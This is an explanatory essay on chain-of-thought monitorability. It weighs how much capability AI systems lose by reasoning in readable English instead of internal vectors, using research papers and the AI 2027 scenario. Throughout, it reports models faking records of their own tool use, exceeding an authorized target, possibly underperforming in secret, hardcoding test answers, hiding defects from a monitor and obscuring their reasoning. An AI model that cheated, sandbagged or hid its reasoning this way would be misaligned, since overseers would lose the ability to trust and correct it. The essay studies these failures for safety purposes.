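People alarmed by Astra mostly worry about what comes next. Once a company has a working looped model, it can raise the number of loops far more easily than it can build a deeper network. Buck Shlegeris, Greenblatt's colleague at Redwood Research, warned that OpenAI can now increase the recurrence massively. Competitors may feel free to go further, and outsiders have little way of checking how far anyone has gone. A model might also need less hidden reasoning to do harm than people once assumed. In the Hugging Face incident, models faked records of their own tool use. A model that could plan this without writing the plan down could then use the faked records to hide the rest of its reasoning.

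The case for reassurance is that a model that runs 32 layers twice should be no harder to monitor than an ordinary model with 64, and that Astra still has to write out any long reasoning. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions as well as its words. OpenAI reports that in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. But such results are now harder to rely on, because OpenAI admits that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model secretly tried to underperform on a test.

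If OpenAI is right that the loops had little to do with the decline in monitorability, looping is less worrying, but the plan in the slowdown ending looks less likely to work. In that plan, OpenBrain gives up a better architecture to get readable reasoning. OpenAI reportedly held its architecture back for the same reason, and monitorability still fell as its models became more capable. In the system card, OpenAI promises not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it gives no number for the limit. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress in general. If he is right, a company that lets its models become unreadable might be unable to use the performance it gains in tests.

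## What does it cost to keep written reasoning readable?

In an ordinary transformer, long reasoning has to pass through text, but that text doesn't have to be clear English. A model could use a private shorthand, mix languages or leave out the steps an overseer most wants to see. So Safer-1 might lose some capability by keeping its words understandable, in addition to what it loses by giving up vectors.

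### Legible, faithful and monitorable

A chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. It is monitorable if an observer can use it to predict something they care about, such as whether the model is cheating. For example, a coding model that can't fix a bug might cheat by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected results.

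| What the model writes first | Legible? | Faithful? | Monitorable for cheating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear account of a repair it never makes | Yes | No | No |
| "tst vals → hardcd, skip fix" | Barely | Yes | Only if the monitor can decode it |
| "I'll just return the expected values", with nothing about how it found them | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Legibility is the easiest of the three to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used an AI model to grade chains of thought on difficult tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1 all scored above 99% on legibility. The paper also measured coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro again scored above 99%, and the others scored roughly 95–98%.

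Even a reader who follows every sentence of a model's reasoning may not know which ones affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) introduces a measure of how much each step influences the answer, and tests whether the important steps can be identified from the text alone. They could be identified reasonably well when the model's answer was wrong, but hardly at all when it was right.

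Monitoring can also fail because of the monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, distinguish two kinds of error. A monitor may wrongly infer from the reasoning what the model will do, or it may infer this correctly but fail to classify it as misbehaviour. They expect the second kind to dominate with current models, because a plausible excuse easily distracts monitors. If so, a company could get some of the benefit of more readable reasoning by paying for a better monitor, without reducing the model's capability.

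### Does training pull models away from English?

Reinforcement learning usually rewards a model for its final answer, regardless of how readable its reasoning is. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an early example, R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with rewards only for correct answers and a basic format. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

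Later models have produced stranger reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage of GPT-5's reasoning with the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." The paper also describes a 2025 study by Jose, who used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in the reasoning of frontier models. Jose found apparent nonsense inside otherwise valid reasoning, and removing it lowered performance considerably.

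This suggests the odd passages helped the models. As in the memento experiment, though, the drop is probably larger than the loss for a model that had never learned to rely on them.

To test the effect of training directly, Sullivan and Koller trained three small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, each in two ways, by imitating written solutions and by reinforcement learning on answers alone. Other small models then read part of each chain of thought, without the question, and guessed its final answer. They did worse on the chains from reinforcement learning for Llama and Gemma, but the training method made almost no difference for Qwen.

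Their explanation is that Qwen had little to learn. Before any training, it already produced the right answer to about 61% of the problems, and often its only failure was that it kept writing afterward. Llama and Gemma started below 10% and had to find new ways of reasoning. If that is right, drift will be worst on tasks that no model can do yet, which are the ones frontier companies most want to train on. But three small models and one set of problems can't establish this.

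Separate training runs also changed the models' written reasoning in different ways. Llama and Gemma models trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following their sister models' chains of thought than models trained by imitation were. A company therefore couldn't rely on a second copy, trained on the same data, to translate the first one's reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't prove that keeping reasoning readable reduces capability, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. If people sometimes get 17 × 6 wrong, a model that always answers 102 has drifted infinitely far from them, even if it writes its working exactly as a person would. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if people's reasoning on a hard problem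 leads to wrong answers, a model that writes the same reasoning and gets the right answer must mean something different by it. That may be true, but the model could also write a new and correct argument in plain English. The theorem doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a given limit, and their experiments don't test this.

Some evidence points the other way. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made models more monitorable as a by-product, though allowing longer reasoning during training may have weakened the effect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in two of the company's frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Astra has since proved harder to monitor than its predecessor, but mostly because it writes less. According to *open weight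 training practices and implications for cot*, a review of how developers train open models, most models still reason understandably in the situations that matter, despite occasional gibberish.

A company can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor without training on it. If the company rewards the model for safe-looking answers, the habit may spread to the chain of thought, because the same network writes both. Training may also reinforce safe-looking thoughts because they tend to lead to safe-looking answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* demonstrates both effects, so OpenBrain's rule against training the thoughts to look nice would not be enough alone. In the paper's tests, its two remedies improved both monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

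### Insisting on one language

To stop R1 from mixing languages in its chain of thought, DeepSeek gave it an extra reward equal to the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this slightly reduced performance. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, and coding scores fell a little.

That is a very small loss in capability, but the reward provides only part of what an overseer needs. The phrase "ear illusions" would earn the full reward because it consists entirely of English words, whether or not an overseer could understand it.

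The capability penalty can be larger when a model has to reason in a language it handles less well. *Think Natively* (2025) describes M-Thinker, a model trained to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed the language reward, accuracy improved, but the model answered every question in English. Safer-1 has to think in English, presumably its strongest language, so it should avoid most of this penalty.

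Models can also pass an automatic language check without reasoning fully in the required language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that M-Thinker's reasoning often contained Chinese and English words, with just enough of the required language to pass. When a model evades the rule this way, its accuracy is weak evidence of how much following the rule would reduce its performance.

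Mixing languages doesn't necessarily help a model think. In *Logic-RL* (2025), responses that mixed languages earned lower rewards than those that didn't. But the model may have mixed languages more often on harder problems, so this doesn't prove that mixing caused the lower rewards.

*CLORE* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a plain-language requirement. During reinforcement learning, a second model edits the first model's correct solutions, deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and anything written after the problem is solved. The first model then learns to prefer the edited versions. With a common training method and a seven-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, average accuracy over five mathematics tests was 52.3% with editing and 52.2% without it, and the chains of thought were about 20% shorter with editing. With another training method,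 accuracy fell from 53.0% without editing to 51.3% with it.

So a model can learn to do without the illegible parts with little or no loss of performance, at least in mathematics. But the editor removed three kinds of text at once, and much of what it removed may have been repetition. Some of the deleted text might also have been useful to a monitor.

Another approach is to let the model solve the problem by any method and deal with readability afterwards. Kirchner and Chen (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, found that training only for correct answers can make written solutions to school mathematics harder to check. They trained one model to write solutions that a smaller model could verify, and a "sneaky" one to get wrong solutions accepted. People became better at checking the first model's solutions as training went on.

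Training one model to be both correct and easy to check can reduce its accuracy, which researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by training a separate translator to rewrite the solver's solutions, without changing the solver. The rewritten solutions looked easier to check, and accuracy didn't fall. This would help someone check whether a proof is right, but it would help OpenBrain much less, because the rewritten solution might not include what the solver was planning while it worked.

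### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A company might also get more readable reasoning by choosing a different size of model. To study this, OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments in total. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the answer changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor has to predict something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

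The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears).

A monitor's score is the share of cheating it catches multiplied by the share of honest work it clears. One that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest work.

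OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about 100-fold, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A small model at high effort could also perform as well as a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, presumably because it has to do more of its work in text.

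However, the small model may need so many more tokens that it costs more to run. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". Suppose, for illustration, that a large model solves a problem with 1,000 tokens for $1. A model a quarter of the size costs a quarter as much per token but needs 8,000 tokens, so the same result costs $2 and comes with eight times as much text to read.

OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. The company in this example could instead have spent its $2 on the large model, let it think for 2,000 tokens, and probably got a better answer. The tax is the difference in quality between that answer and the small model's. OpenAI describes this loss as small and the gain in monitorability as large, but gives no overall figure for the loss or the extra compute.

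The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which could matter more than money to a company in a race. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one was a noticeable outlier. The capability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training. The trade also has a limit, since a task that needs the largest model at its highest effort may be beyond any smaller model.

The model can write some of the extra text later, when someone needs it. OpenAI found that monitors did better if they asked the model a follow-up question after it had answered, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and then read its new chain of thought. The model's answers to these questions helped less than the reasoning behind them. A company could limit follow-up questions to work that looks suspicious, so that the model wouldn't have to write long reasoning every time.

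### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried rewarding a model for reasoning that reveals what it is about to do. The model answers each question x several times. For an answer o that follows a chain of thought z, the reward is

(1 / length of o) × [log P(o | x, z) − log(average of P(o | x, z′) over all the sampled chains z′)].

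Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and an average probability of 20% across all the chains for that question. The reward is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If the answer is equally likely after every chain, the reward is zero, because reading the chain wouldn't help anyone predict the answer.

Training concentrates on the least informative chains of thought. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which answers follow from a given chain, which makes it harder for the model to develop a private code. Training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy a particular one.

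The researchers applied this to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, and to a version they had first trained to keep its reasoning short. The table gives accuracy under the looser of their two limits on how far the model could change.

| Version of the model | GPQA (science) | MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4% | 78.6% | 77.9% |
| Original, then trained to be informative | 49.6% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
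| Trained to be brief | 44.3% | 75.5% | 58.8% |
| Trained to be brief, then to be informative | 46.6% | 76.7% | 64.2% |

Training for informative reasoning didn't meaningfully reduce accuracy. Accuracy on AIME improved, but that isn't strong evidence of a benefit because there were only 60 problems.

On GPQA, the looser setting lengthened the original model's reasoning chains from an average of 71 sentences to 115, or 62%, without improving accuracy. The stricter limit lengthened them by 14%. If a model's speed depended only on how much it writes, it would take about 1.6 times as long with the looser setting.

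Training the model to be brief was much worse for capability. It cut the typical chain on GPQA from 681 tokens to 230, but accuracy on AIME fell by 19 points and the reasoning became less monitorable. Further training for informative reasoning recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on GPQA, kept 80% of the savings in tokens and brought back some of the accuracy. A company that shortens its models' reasoning to save money may lose readability and performance together, and can then regain some of both. (The monitorability figures need some caution. An appendix gives the retrained models lower scores than the 56% implies, perhaps because the researchers graded them separately.)

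The researchers also tested models that had learned to hide things. One, a customer-support model, denied product defects in 56% of the relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 40% of those denials. After the training, the model denied defects 25% of the time and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. In a coding test, the share of cheating that the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%. The model also cheated much less often, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained. The researchers had made all these models deceptive on purpose, and it isn't known whether the method works as well on stronger agents whose problems arise naturally.

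*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training models for faithfulness with other models as listeners to their reasoning. This training also tended to make the reasoning easier to follow. The gains in accuracy and in one measure of faithfulness disappeared when there was only one listener, which suggests that a model can adapt to a single listener without becoming clearer to others.

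Methods like these don't fit well with OpenBrain's plan because they train the chain of thought directly, although they reward it for being informative rather than for looking harmless. A model trained this way may get better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Anwar and colleagues tested their retrained models on GPQA and found no meaningful increase in this ability after adjusting for the length of the chains.

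### What readable reasoning gives back

Readable reasoning can also make a company more productive. Other models can learn from it, continue it or check it, and people can find where it went wrong.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how useful models' reasoning is to weaker models. The researchers collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and had two small models continue each one from progressively longer portions. More accurate models tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked second to last for usefulness.

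But Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate models, ranked first, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked third, so a strong model can produce reasoning that others can use. Both wrote long, repetitive chains, however, and the models with the shortest chains mostly ranked in the lower half. As in Anwar's experiments, much of the penalty for readable reasoning seems to be extra text. Useful chains also helped weak models check work in mathematics and logic, but helped less when checking depended on knowing facts.

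People can also correct a model's behaviour by editing its readable reasoning, but anyone who can edit it can sabotage the model the same way. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this on a model that controls a robot and writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers named the wrong object in the instruction, the robot often failed. Replacing its reasoning with a version that named the right object recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Putting the wrong object into the reasoning when the instruction was correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points.

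In AI research, readable reasoning may be most valuable for catching bad experiments. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Tomek Korbak and 40 co-authors, points out that researchers who read a model's reasoning can notice when a test is broken, when the model has memorised the answers, or when it knows it is being tested. A company that can't read the reasoning might waste weeks on a misleading result. The accuracy comparisons above don't count this benefit, so they may overstate the net loss from keeping reasoning readable.

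Korbak and his co-authors ask developers to evaluate monitorability, report the scores in system cards (the documents that accompany new models), and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

Using the scores in this way could mean giving up some capability. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model, which may be less capable. If a new architecture would make the reasoning unreadable, the developer should consider whether to go ahead, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model. But the paper sets no minimum score, and it says a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a large improvement in alignment.

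## Is a fall from 70x to 20x plausible?

Agent-4's multiplier is 3.5 times Safer-1's. The loss of vectors could explain that whole gap only if vectors helped far more than they have in any experiment. Agent-4 and Safer-1 differ in other ways too, and several of these would have made Safer-1 weaker even if OpenBrain had kept neuralese.

### What else changed

| | Agent-4 in October 2027 | Safer-1 |
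|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A copy of Agent-3 | Agent-2's pretraining |
| Later training | A huge program on top of everything Agent-3 had learned | About a month |
| Long reasoning | Vectors | English |
| Memory and messages | Vectors, until OpenBrain locks the memory bank | English |
| Safeguards that slow the work | Other AIs check its output | Paraphrasers, and separate copies to plan, explain and carry out large tasks |

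The two systems share most of their training environment, which makes the comparison a little fairer. But OpenBrain may have had to build Safer-1 without Agent-4's help; the scenario is inconsistent on this point. A fair test of neuralese would compare Safer-1 with a second model that was also built in a month from Agent-2's pretraining but kept neuralese. That model would probably also fall well short of 70x.

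The scenario doesn't isolate the benefit of neuralese when OpenBrain adds it, either. Agent-3 gets neuralese in March 2027 together with iterated distillation and amplification, and the multiplier rises from 3 in January to 4. Even if neuralese caused the entire increase, that would be a factor of only 1.33. Most of the climb to 70 comes later. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe OpenBrain training Agent-3 on research problems that a thousand copies must solve together, and Agent-3 then finding ways for its successor to learn from less data. Neuralese may help with all of this, especially the teamwork, so its total benefit could exceed 1.33.

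The other breakthrough doesn't need vectors, because a model can do the long first round of reasoning in English. Safer-1 could benefit from it as much as Agent-4 did. But the technique works by moving reasoning out of the text and into single steps, so it would leave less for an overseer to read.

Safer-1 reasons in text and has a multiplier of 20. It uses the pretraining of Agent-2, which had a multiplier of 3. On a logarithmic scale, the rise from 3 to 20 is 60% of the improvement from Agent-2 to Agent-4. So in the story, most of what OpenBrain learned in 2027 still works without neuralese.

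### Eight years or three months

One way to judge the size of the gap is to convert it into research time. OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 in August, 50 in September and 70 in October. Safer-1's 20 therefore puts the company back to roughly where it was in August, or slightly earlier. Two months of work at a multiplier of 25 is worth 50 months of research by humans alone, and at 70 it is worth 140 months. If the multiplier rises steadily between the three dates, the total is

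(25 + 50)/2 + (50 + 70)/2 = 97.5 months,

or about eight years of algorithmic progress at human speed.

Experiments on architectures usually report how much computation a design saves. To convert a saving into time, one can ask how long ordinary research would take to find an equally large one:

years = ln(saving) / ln(yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency).

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given amount of computation achieves, and a common estimate is that it triples every year. *SMELT* extrapolates that looping would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 1.3 at a larger budget than it tested. At the estimated rate, that saving equals ln 1.3 / ln 3 = 0.24 years of progress, or about three months.

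The growth rate may have risen recently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithmic improvements at Anthropic now arrive 2.5 to 3 times as fast as they did before AI began to contribute much. Because the improvements multiply, a threefold yearly gain would become a yearly gain of about 16 times (3^2.5) to 27 times (3^3).

| Computation saved | If efficiency doubles yearly | If it triples | If it grows 20-fold |
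|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 1.7 months | 1.0 month | 0.4 months |
| 1.3-fold | 4.5 months | 2.9 months | 1.1 months |
| 1.9-fold | 11 months | 7 months | 2.6 months |
| 10-fold | 40 months | 25 months | 9 months |

The 1.9-fold row is close to the best saving that Huang and colleagues found for feedback at a fixed model size, and the tenfold row is hypothetical. Only the doubling and tripling columns are in months of research at human speed, the same speed assumed for the eight years above. The last column is for a company that already has a lot of help from AI. Such a company could make up a 1.3-fold loss in about a month.

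None of these savings is close to eight years of progress. If efficiency tripled every year for that long, it would grow more than 7,000-fold. That figure is probably too high, because research has diminishing returns. The scenario's own GPT-4 example allows only five to ten more halvings of cost, or a 32-fold to 1,024-fold improvement, but even 32-fold is far more than 1.3-fold. If Agent-4 lost only three months of human-speed progress, its multiplier would fall from 70 to about 68.

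This comparison could still underestimate the benefit of vectors. The savings were measured in models with at most 54 billion parameters, mostly on text prediction and short problems. They may be smaller or larger in a model many times that size, or may matter most in work that takes days. They also cover only loops and feedback, while Safer-1 loses vector memory and messages too.

### If vectors make a model think faster

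A model that thinks in vectors might do more research in a day, which a saving in training compute doesn't measure. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter equally. The speed of algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labor, so four times as much labor makes progress only twice as fast. A 3.5-fold drop in the multiplier would therefore require cutting labor by a factor of 3.5², or about 12.

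In the *Latent-GRPO* comparison, the model that reasoned in words used 3.3 times as many tokens as the one that reasoned in vectors. If Agent-4 had to work 3.3 times more slowly on everything, its multiplier would fall by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8, from 70 to about 38. Slower memory and messages, and any extra text needed to keep the reasoning readable, would bring it closer to 20.

This estimate is much more favorable to the scenario than the one from training compute, but less reliable. It takes a ratio from mathematics problems, where the model that reasoned in text was weak, and applies it to all of AI research. It also assumes that the agents' work is all thinking, though they spend some time running code and waiting for it to finish.

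Progress in *AI 2027* depends more on "research taste", meaning skill at deciding what to study and which experiments to run, than on faster thinking. In March, Agent-3's copies do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed, but the multiplier is still only 4. It rises much further once the AIs' research taste improves. If vectors greatly improve research taste, a large penalty is plausible. No experiment has yet tested whether they do.

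### Could a readable model reach 20 at all?

Some readers instead think 20 is too high. In the race ending's timeline, OpenBrain's AIs overtake the best human researchers at every part of AI research in August 2027, when the multiplier is 25. A multiplier of 20 therefore implies a system about as good as those researchers, and Safer-1 has to reach that level while thinking in English.

A commentator on LessWrong argued in late 2025 that this probably can't be done, using the time horizons that METR measures:

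1. To automate coding, a model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a month. Such a model would succeed half the time on tasks of about 800 hours.
2. Reinforcement learning can make a model's horizon at most about 20 times as long as that of its base model, so the base model needs a horizon of 40 hours.
3. GPT-4.5 managed about 30 minutes without that training. Extending the trend to 40 hours takes about 3,300 times as much computation as GPT-4.5 used, and far more text than anyone could collect.

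On this view, the first superhuman coders will need neuralese or another new architecture, and OpenBrain couldn't return to a 2025-style chain of thought and still have a system worth using.

The second step is the weakest, because the limit of 20 comes from a handful of models released up to August 2025, when progress seemed to be slowing. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's updated estimates have horizons for recent models doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year, instead of doubling every seven months. It also considers a return to the slower rate by the end of 2026. The third step is very uncertain too. The commentator estimates that it would take anywhere from 9 to more than a million times GPT-4.5's computation, and the low end is within what the same post considers feasible.

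The theory of written reasoning doesn't support a hard ceiling either, since a model that can write enough steps can solve any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A practical ceiling is still possible, because although human researchers share their results in words, much of their skill may be judgment they can't put into words. A model would have to fit that judgment into a single pass or learn to write it out.

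The 20x figure may also be too low. OpenBrain knows by October which training environments and algorithms work, and can reuse most of them. If architecture is worth only a few months of research, a readable system with the same amount of training as Agent-4 should come close to 70x. Most of the gap would then come from the rushed month of development. In the story, Safer-2 has a similar readable architecture and roughly matches October's Agent-4 by January 2028.

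The large gap would be more plausible if the vector methods of 2027 were much better than those of 2026. *AI 2027* forecasts that they will be, and in its scenario OpenBrain has thousands of automated researchers looking for improvements by the time it finds neuralese. Today's small gains can't rule this out, because nobody has published results from training a frontier-sized model to think in vectors for thousands of steps. But the forecast depends on an improvement much larger than any seen so far, and the same automated researchers could find better ways to train readable models.

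### How much AI sped up research in 2026

The most detailed evidence about a real company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

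The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

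Anthropic's own figures are similar. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up below 2x. The private version had a central estimate just under 2x, and METR calculated 1.97x from one of its indicators.

Because the multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithmic progress, doubling overall progress requires a multiplier above 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates the required multiplier at about 2.5 to 3. This is close to Agent-2's multiplier of 3 in January 2027, when it still reasons in text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that reality is several months ahead of the scenario.

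In Cotra's model, this takes four to nine times as much research labor, and perhaps ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic employees informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The two numbers agree well, but the employees' figure is weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

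Code output is also hard to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work from how much more code they produce, though others at METR disagree with the conclusion. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI makes coding instant, they can produce only twice as much code, as long as each piece still needs the same amount of other work. A larger increase means either that AI speeds up the other work too or that the extra code is less valuable. One commenter on Kwa's analysis described the second case, in which a team now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

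Anthropic also estimates, in September 2026 figures based on ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If that 26% took no time and nothing else changed, research and development as a whole would go 1 / 0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would therefore require Claude to help a lot with the other 74% as well.

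Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and hasn't published the architecture of its released or internal models. If they are ordinary transformers with a written chain of thought, then such models can already give a multiplier of about 3. If Anthropic uses loops or vector memory internally, that multiplier is weaker evidence of what Safer-1 could do. METR's assessment was also about speed, so it doesn't establish that people could understand the models' reasoning well enough to catch a scheming one.

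In either case, a multiplier of 3 is far below 20. With progress growing as the square root of labor, reaching 3 takes 9 times as much labor, and reaching 20 takes 400 times as much. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next year, which makes reaching 20 with readable models more plausible. But the scenario's text and vector systems don't diverge until Agent-3 arrives, at a multiplier of 4, and the available estimates for Anthropic are still below that.

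### Until Safer-3

Even in the scenario, the penalty doesn't last long. Safer-2 has closed the gap by January 2028, and in February Safer-3 returns to an architecture like Agent-4's and reaches a multiplier of 200. Safer-2 can read Safer-3's thoughts, though people can't, so OpenBrain uses Safer-2 as an interpreter and stops requiring English.

Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending, a delay of about four months. OpenBrain spends part of that time investigating Agent-4 and working out how to train an aligned system, which it would have had to do with any architecture. The delay would have been longer if the government hadn't more than doubled the company's share of the world's computing power.

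Four months matter a lot in the story because DeepCent is only two months behind. A company with a one-year lead could accept the same penalty and stay ahead. The penalty ends so soon only because Safer-2 is trustworthy and can understand Safer-3. If it couldn't, OpenBrain would have to keep its models thinking in English while its rivals' vector methods improved, and the gap could grow with each generation.
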